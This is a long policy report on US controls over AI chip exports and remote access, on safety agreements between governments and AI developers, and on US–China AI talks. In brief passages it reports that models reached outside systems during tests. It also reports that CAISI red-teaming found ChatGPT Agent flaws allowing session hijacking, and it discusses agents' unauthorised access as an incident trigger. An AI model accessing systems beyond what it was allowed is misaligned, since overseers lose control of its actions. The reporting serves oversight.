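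BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers especially prone to diversion. It will consider how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with American officials. National Law Review (2026) describes an exemption for buyers with American headquarters or parent companies, whose suppliers must report the chips, quantities and users to BIS each month. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones because they can expand without waiting for a licence.

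Singapore's inclusion shows that a political partnership offers little protection. Singapore was among the first to sign Pax Silica, an American-led declaration of December 2025 on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that if governments tolerate evasion, Commerce may go beyond a licence requirement and impose import restrictions or blacklist companies. It also reports that, shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

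### What 12 million TPP can train

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives its TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed a combined TPP of 12 million. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that 223 of the newer B300 chips would also be enough, or four of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks.

The formula for training compute converts this into a yearly total. Rounding to 750 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and assuming 40 per cent utilisation over the 31.5 million seconds in a year:

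750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a quarter of the estimated compute for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A customer just under the threshold would need about four years to match that training run, and the resulting model would be badly out of date by then.

With 750 chips, a developer could train some more efficient models within a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak speed on 16-bit numbers but slower connections between chips. Running all year, 750 chips provide 6.6 million hours, enough to train V3 more than twice. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments, so developing such a model would take more chip time.

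The threshold therefore blocks a frontier training run at a single rented site, but it still allows training capable smaller models, fine-tuning and many experiments. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit from several unrelated providers and use each site for separate work. But if it connected the sites to train one large model, BIS could treat them as linked and count their capacity together.

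The limit is strict by earlier standards. The AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era framework that the new rule formally repeals, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. But the new control covers only data centres abroad, which leaves a large gap. The rule's text does not cover a Chinese company that rents the same chips in Virginia, because nobody has exported them. The US government may be less concerned about that case because it has direct authority over the data centre's operator.

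### The dispute over legal authority

BIS has authority over exports of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing time sends none of these to the customer, and BIS used to advise that the service was outside its regulations. It also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over cloud access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress never passed the bill, and questions whether BIS has the authority to impose all of the new rule without it.

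BIS can reply that it is regulating the chips, not the service. American export controls have long restricted what buyers do with goods after delivery, and the rule treats a change to a forbidden use as a new transfer of the hardware. This argument works best for future sales, where the supplier can refuse to ship. It is weaker for data centres that already have their chips and must now seek a licence to keep serving existing customers. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not specify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

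Since October 2023, BIS regulations have required a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says that this requirement always covered chips in someone else's data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". They are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice, which companies relied on when they built data centres and signed contracts.

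Many operators will probably comply even if they think the rule exceeds BIS's powers. Those that miss the 90-day deadline could "face future export restrictions", and a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers.

### Evidence of diversion

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the best-known suspected case. The Indian Express' *Nvidia's China loophole*, relaying a CNN investigation, describes it as one of Asia's biggest buyers of American chips. The article says officials in Singapore and the United States were concerned that Megaspeed was passing the chips to Chinese customers. Megaspeed says it takes its duties under American export law extremely seriously. According to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026), the United States has blacklisted the company and its affiliates, which now need a special licence to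 do business there.

Singapore opened an investigation in February 2025 into matters including possible false declarations about server purchases. Head Topics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) reports that Singapore later found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed a crime. Singapore needed proof of an offence under its own law, but Washington could blacklist the company without a conviction.

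Chinese company filings provide more concrete evidence. In January 2025 a Shanghai company pledged 193 servers, worth about $73 million, as security for a loan. Freedom Bunker's *Mapping Alleged Chinese Spy Network Behind Banned Nvidia Chip Flows To China* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, says that 22 of them were Dell machines containing H800s, which Aperia, a Singapore firm, had originally bought. Another 52 were Super Micro machines containing H100s or H200s. The United States restricts the sale of all these chips to China. The filings do not show how the chips got there, and Aperia denies wrongdoing. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports on another set of buyers that the controls were supposed to exclude.

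If those 74 servers held eight chips each, a common arrangement, they contained 592 chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate for all smuggling by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, more than a thousand times as many. The difference does not disprove the estimate, because smugglers try to leave no records. But the filings can show only that restricted chips reached China, and the scale of the trade remains very uncertain.

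Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate, 290,000, equals more than 380 clusters at the November rule's new threshold. If that estimate is roughly right, Chinese developers have far more smuggled computing power than a small rented cluster could give them. Stopping large rentals would still hurt them, but the licence requirement for the five countries may matter more if it slows the flow of physical chips.

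### Are these safety conditions?

Almost all the conditions are meant to keep chips away from rivals or to secure American supplies. The July rule lets the Emirati armed forces obtain chips without a licence and requires no tests of the models trained on them. The independent laboratories in the H200 rule check the hardware. The November rule limits who can rent a cluster, but a customer from a permitted country can use one to train a model with dangerous abilities without telling anyone.

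The 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42 comes closest to a safety agreement because it mentions responsible development and deployment. But "responsible" can mean almost anything unless the parties define it, whereas G42's break with its Chinese partners was a specific change that outsiders could observe. Later American rules did not build on the agreement's language about responsible development and deployment.

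Supporters of the controls could argue that denying chips to China is a safety measure. If a hostile government might use advanced AI for cyberattacks or weapons, limiting its compute reduces the danger, and a larger American lead might give American developers more time to test their models. The claim about limiting compute is reasonable for the users whom the controls actually stop. The claim about a larger lead depends on developers using the extra time for testing, which none of these rules requires. The argument also fits badly with the policy on sales to China, which allows H200s into the country even though American officials have the least control over their use there.

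Some of the conditions would still be useful for safety. Protection against intruders makes it harder to steal a model, and customer checks make it harder for an anonymous group to rent a large cluster. A government that wanted to know about large training runs would also need to know who was renting the machines, and data centres must now find this out to get American chips. BIS could add a duty to test or report the most capable models, although that would raise further questions about its legal authority.

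The larger obstacle is that Washington also uses its bargaining power for other goals. It has sought separation from China, foreign investment, help against Iran and perhaps the ownership of G42. Each new demand makes the chips less attractive to the buyer, so a safety condition would have to compete with these goals. G42's willingness to drop its Chinese partners suggests that buyers will accept demanding terms for American chips, but Washington has not yet tried to make a serious safety test one of those terms.

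## Safety agreements between governments and AI developers

Governments usually seek safety promises from AI developers in agreements that don't cover chip supply. These agreements differ most in how much they require of the developer. In a public pledge, a company announces how it intends to behave. In a testing agreement, it gives a government institute access to its models. A code of practice describes an accepted way to meet a legal duty, and a statute imposes that duty.

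| Form | What the developer owes | What the government owes | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The conduct it announced | Usually nothing | The company, or an auditor it hires | Bad publicity, and possibly a case for deceiving the public |
| Testing agreement | Access to models, often before release | Confidentiality and feedback | The government institute, as far as its access allows | No penalty; either side can walk away |
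| Code of practice tied to a law | The measures in the code, or another way of meeting the law | More predictable enforcement | A regulator | Fines under the law behind the code |
| Statutory duty | Whatever the law requires | Fair procedure and protection of secrets | A regulator or public prosecutor | Fines or orders to change or withdraw a product |

### Public pledges

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more joined that September. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming), guard their unreleased model weights (the parameters a thief would need to run a copy), report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, and share information about risks. The promises covered only models more powerful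 than those already on the market, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same subjects took effect. The government accepted no duties in the text and appointed nobody to check whether the companies complied.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Sixteen companies signed, including G42 and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, though some missed that date. The framework had to set thresholds, meaning levels of risk that the company would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below these thresholds. This promise limits what companies can do, but each company chooses its own thresholds, decides whether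 a model has crossed them, and can rewrite its framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose secretariat belongs to a research academy under China's industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their work. The commitments closely resemble the Western pledges, which suggests that Chinese and Western developers can accept the same basic practices. Chinese developers are also subject to binding rules on generative AI. Since August 2023, these rules have required companies to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The pledge covers technical risks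 that these rules, which mainly concern content, leave out.

### Testing agreements

Testing agreements let a government examine developers' models for itself. In August 2024 the American institute now called CAISI signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two earlier agreements. Britain's AISI has memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

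The institutes share their test results with the companies and keep the companies' information confidential. Outsiders learn only what the parties choose to publish. None of these agreements lets the institute delay a release, and a company that withheld a model from testing would face no fine.

The access has still been useful. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could combine them with another technique to take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It had good reason to do so, since the flaws endangered its customers and were easy to fix. A finding that required months of delay would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

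### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 President Trump extended this kind of testing to the intelligence agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

For the review, the agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of military networks, decides which models exceed the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model in development is likely to qualify. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The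 developer and the government choose these partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defences before attackers obtain anything similar.

*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, describes the process as a review before public release. The order itself counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which would normally come before the public release. The government might therefore see a model well before the public does, but 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

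Competition with other countries shaped this limit. Taft reports that the White House called off a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that the order could make the United States less competitive, and that the final version cut the proposed window from 90 days to 30. Evaluators would therefore have two fewer months to build any new tests they needed for an unfamiliar model.

The order also bars using its provisions to require a licence or approval for new models. If the NSA found that a model could disable a power grid, it could warn the developer and help defenders prepare, but the order would give it no power to stop the release. In return for access, the government must protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property, and guard against leaks by its staff.

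PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls Trump's new order a full circle, because he had revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office. Biden's order used emergency powers over industry to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results. Trump's order is weaker in that developers can decline to take part, though it offers the government a closer look at the models themselves.

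Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order is voluntary in form but builds significant institutions, including the classified benchmarks and the review window. If Congress later made testing compulsory, the agencies would already have the staff, the tests and some experience of running them.

The public can judge little of this so far. An official told CBS News that the framework was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The order required agencies to design the framework with AI developers, yet Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details by the day officials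 were due to brief them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because publishing the cyber tests would help attackers and let developers train models specifically to pass them. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rest of the agreement. Semafor notes that companies outside the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to join, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company that claims to have joined is meeting the terms.

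### Europe's code and its fines

Developers that decline to sign the EU's code of practice must still comply with the EU AI Act. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that amount.

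These duties are broad, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, spells out a way to meet them. Its safety chapter applies only to the models with systemic risk. The developer writes a framework that defines which risks it will accept, and covers at least four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
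- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Before release, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report that describes the model and explains why it considers the risks acceptable. It must generally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. After a serious incident, the developer must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

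A developer that follows the code gets more predictable treatment. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and it can take their commitments into account when setting fines. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both must still obey the Act. They have to show in some other way that they comply, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

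The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay as much as €1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Unlike the institutes in Britain and the United States, the Commission does not need the developer's consent.

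Under the code, each company still proposes its own boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risk, much as in the Seoul commitments. But it must now explain its choice to a regulator that can reject the explanation and impose a fine.

### How American states turned pledges into duties

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but several states have made parts of the earlier pledges compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, as companies had voluntarily pledged to do in Seoul, and to comply with them. It also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks.

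Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The most extensive duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. For a company that spends hundreds of millions on one training run, the fine probably matters less than the investigation and publicity.

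New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, and that California enacted laws in October 2026 creating a process to validate AI auditors.

A bipartisan draft in Congress would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). OpenAI's June blueprint instead proposes a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, as Khan (2026) discusses in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this approach, since a single national standard based on rules it already has to follow would cost it less than a growing set of different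 ones. The proposal would also extend the duties in those state laws to developers across the country.

### The White House Accord, layer by layer

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. The missing signatures matter because both companies build their own models and rent computing capacity to other developers.

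The text fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. It describes four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length.

**Internal controls.** Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this last clause to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

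The Accord covers training as well as deployment, which improves on rules that begin at release, because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. But it sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, although five of the six signatories had accepted such a limit in Seoul, at least in principle.

A second team inside the company must make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. This separates the people who run a safeguard from those who judge it, as banks do with their internal auditors. The team still works for the company, and the Accord does not protect team members who report something unwelcome.

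An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This commitment is firmer than that of the Seoul signatories, who promised only to consider outside evaluations where appropriate. However, the auditor checks only whether the controls work as the company designed them, so a company with modest controls could pass.

The Accord lets companies choose their auditors and methods. Business Standard notes that it has neither a common, government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An auditor might have helped design the safeguard it reviews, or might agree to exclude the greatest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and reports that clearly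 state their limits. Her company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the gap she identifies is clear from the Accord's text.

An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find. The warnings then reach people with authority over management, though how much authority depends on the company. OpenAI has had a board committee on safety since 2024, with the power to delay a release. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so he can replace the directors.

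None of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the company could keep the finding to itself unless another law required disclosure.

According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, the Accord also sets no deadlines or penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

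### What has followed the Accord

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by four senior officials, to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. One of its leaders is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the group is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. The FTC is also investigating several leading developers for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

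The dates missing from the Accord arrived on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) sets out what the White House said they had agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
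- By the same date, it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

These are the first commitments under the Accord whose breach an outsider could detect, because a company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by New Year. The order of the steps is odd, though, because the auditors will start a month before the minimum standards are due. At first they may have little to measure the controls against, or they may help write the standards they later apply, which is close to the conflict of interest that Desai describes. The standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different sets.

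The signatories promised to meet regularly and develop common standards, but this coordination carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A shared method for testing models is easier to defend in court than an agreement to release them more slowly. Fear of such suits could therefore lead the companies to adopt common testing and documentation standards without agreeing to limit development or releases.

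### Voluntary terms or law

The first argument for voluntary terms is that they can take effect faster than legislation. The Accord's signatories should have auditors in place about three months after signing. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine providers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026. In those five years, chatbots became a mass product, models began to operate computers on their own, and legislators had to add the rules on general-purpose models partway through.

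Voluntary terms are also easier to change. Mondaq argues that developers know things about their systems that regulators may not, and that a rule prescribing every safeguard could soon be out of date. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, welcomes the freedom to choose an auditor without a state licence. It also suggests that the promises have some force, because the FTC might punish a company that publicly made them and then broke them. However, most of the Accord's promises are vague, which makes it harder to prove that a company broke them.

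Access to unreleased models is probably the best argument for voluntary agreements. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have examined such models because developers chose to share them, sometimes with technical help that an inspector could not easily compel. A company that expects a fine for every flaw may show testers as little as it can. This supports cooperation in finding problems, but it doesn't justify letting companies ignore the results. Aviation regulators, for example, collect confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and still ground unsafe aircraft.

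One argument against voluntary terms is that developers can decline them. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, and a new developer could reach the frontier without making any promise. A signatory that spends an extra month on tests gives its competitors a month to gain on it, whereas a law imposes the same delay on everyone it covers. A signatory can also narrow an audit or stop sharing its models, and the government's main response is to put pressure on it through contracts and other business, as the American military did in its dispute with Anthropic.

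The two sides' views of the Accord depend largely on what they expect to follow it. The Accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and California already requires one of them by law, the publication of a safety framework. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the Accord's principles. If the bill passed, the companies would already have the teams, auditors and committees it called for. But the administration has presented the companies' "self-policing" as an alternative to new rules, and if Congress accepts that view, the Accord will have delayed such a law.

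## Safety agreements between states

A government can regulate the developers in its own territory, but a foreign model that goes wrong can still damage the country's hospitals or power grid. States therefore make safety agreements with each other as well as with companies. They can declare a shared concern, have their testing bodies work together, set up a channel for warning each other of incidents, or accept limits on how they develop or use AI. States have signed many declarations but accepted very few limits, since a limit can require a state to give up something its rival keeps.

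### Declarations, testing bodies and a treaty

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the best-known declaration at Bletchley Park, England. The signatories, who included the United States and China, warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether accidental or deliberate. They promised to study the risks together but accepted no obligation to test models or report incidents. The summit's most lasting product is the International AI Safety Report, a regular scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The political consensus ended sooner, at the Paris summit of February 2025, where China signed the closing statement but the United States and Britain refused.

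Cooperation between testing bodies is more practical. In November 2024, the AI institutes of nine countries and the EU formed an international network. For its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. Governments would need to settle such differences before one could rely on another's tests. China does not belong to the network, so Chinese and American evaluators have no regular forum for this work.

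China has proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to coordinate countries' development plans, rules and technical standards, which is broader than testing models for danger. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Those countries are likely candidates for membership, but the partnerships do not commit them to join.

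The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and early signatories included the EU, Britain and the United States. A state that ratifies the treaty must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban uses that don't. But the treaty excludes national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, and lets them choose how to deal with private companies. It therefore leaves out most of what worries rival powers about each other. No agreement between states limits the training of advanced models, although researchers have drafted treaties that would.

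### The United States and China, from Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Chinese officials treated AI talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Under China's approach, a dispute over another issue could halt the AI talks. China suspended the climate talks in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

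In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. It is a political promise that neither side can check, and both remain free to use AI in systems that detect an attack or advise a president. Still, it is unusually precise for an agreement on military AI because it reserves one specific decision for humans.

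After his summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, President Trump told reporters that the two had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Asked which guardrails, he said the standard ones, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). US media had reported three topics for discussion at the summit, according to The Wire China: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups.

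The two governments then prepared for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI, Reuters reported (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed Chinese officials for a warning channel in meetings just before Xi's September visit to Washington (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

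That visit produced an agreement on a dialogue and a channel, and each government published its own account. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose contents also appear in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). A Chinese account, *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, ran in the Los Angeles Times as part of a supplement from Chinese state media.

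| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Topics | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| Human control | Not among the AI terms | Xi called for it in the talks, along with preventing misuse |
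| Meaning of "fairness" in the relationship | Not defined | Includes not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage" |

The practical terms match closely. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The dispute over the name is mostly cosmetic, but the difference in the last row of the table is substantive. Both governments promised a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", but only China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, explained fairness in a way that would rule out the AI lead that Washington openly pursues. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump said during the same visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

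Neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel or what notice each side would give the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks these limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* places more emphasis on institutions, arguing that unless each country has agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up, agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The lack of such agencies looks easier to fix than the competition McGuire describes, since each government can build its own without the other's consent.

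### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Nine days earlier, Bessent had set out an ambitious programme for the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The American rule tightening controls on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the meeting.

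Bessent is the main source for what Trump and Xi agreed about military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he told CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said, more narrowly, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The broader version would rule out a ship's defences firing automatically at an incoming missile, which the narrower one would probably allow.

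The Chinese account is more general than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites both Bessent's claim and a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency, that Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. In the Chinese statement quoted in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi asks for closer communication and coordination to that end. In these passages Xi makes a proposal and does not mention weapons. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported on 20 November that Beijing had also recorded a joint pledge to cooperate more on AI, and that Washington had not yet published its own account. The Chinese wording is compatible with Bessent's claim but doesn't confirm it.

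Even less is known about wider safeguards. Trump had previously said that regulation would help China win, and at the summit he still warned that it could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But on his return he announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them, or how they would apply. Bessent mentioned safeguards besides human involvement, but his reported remarks do not list them. The two countries therefore have no agreed minimum standard for testing, securing or releasing a model, though Trump has said they will work on one.

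*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. Nobody has defined a "major" operation. Human involvement could mean that a person approves each target, approves a whole mission, or only switches the system on. The two armed forces started from loose definitions. A 2023 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can leave the choice of individual targets to a machine. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as having several extreme features, including that nobody can stop them once they start. Under definitions like these, both countries could keep the Shenzhen promise without changing any weapons.

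The understanding may still have some value. Neither country was among the 35 that signed a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026, so even a vague shared principle is progress for them. But the Lima statement is firmer, because both governments published the same commitment about a decision both can identify.

As of early December 2026, Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

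### What a working incident channel needs

The warning channel is the most practical thing the United States and China have agreed to build. It doesn't require either country to slow AI development, and both could benefit from it in the same week. But a telephone line is only the last part of the system, because an official in Washington has to know that something has happened before warning one in Beijing.

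That requires **domestic reporting duties**. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law, and California's law generally counts loss of control over a model as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. China's cybersecurity rules set shorter deadlines. Since November 2025, most network operators have had to report serious incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. Those rules help the authorities learn of attacks on Chinese networks, but a developer whose model has broken into a foreign network might not think they apply.

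The governments must then agree on a **threshold for notice**. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Access is the better trigger for an early warning, because a warning is much less useful once harm is visible. But a threshold based on access would produce far more calls, many of them about trivial intrusions. The governments could use both triggers, with technical staff exchanging routine notices about unauthorised access and senior officials joining when an incident threatens lives or essential services. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would bring in the two leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or something equally critical.

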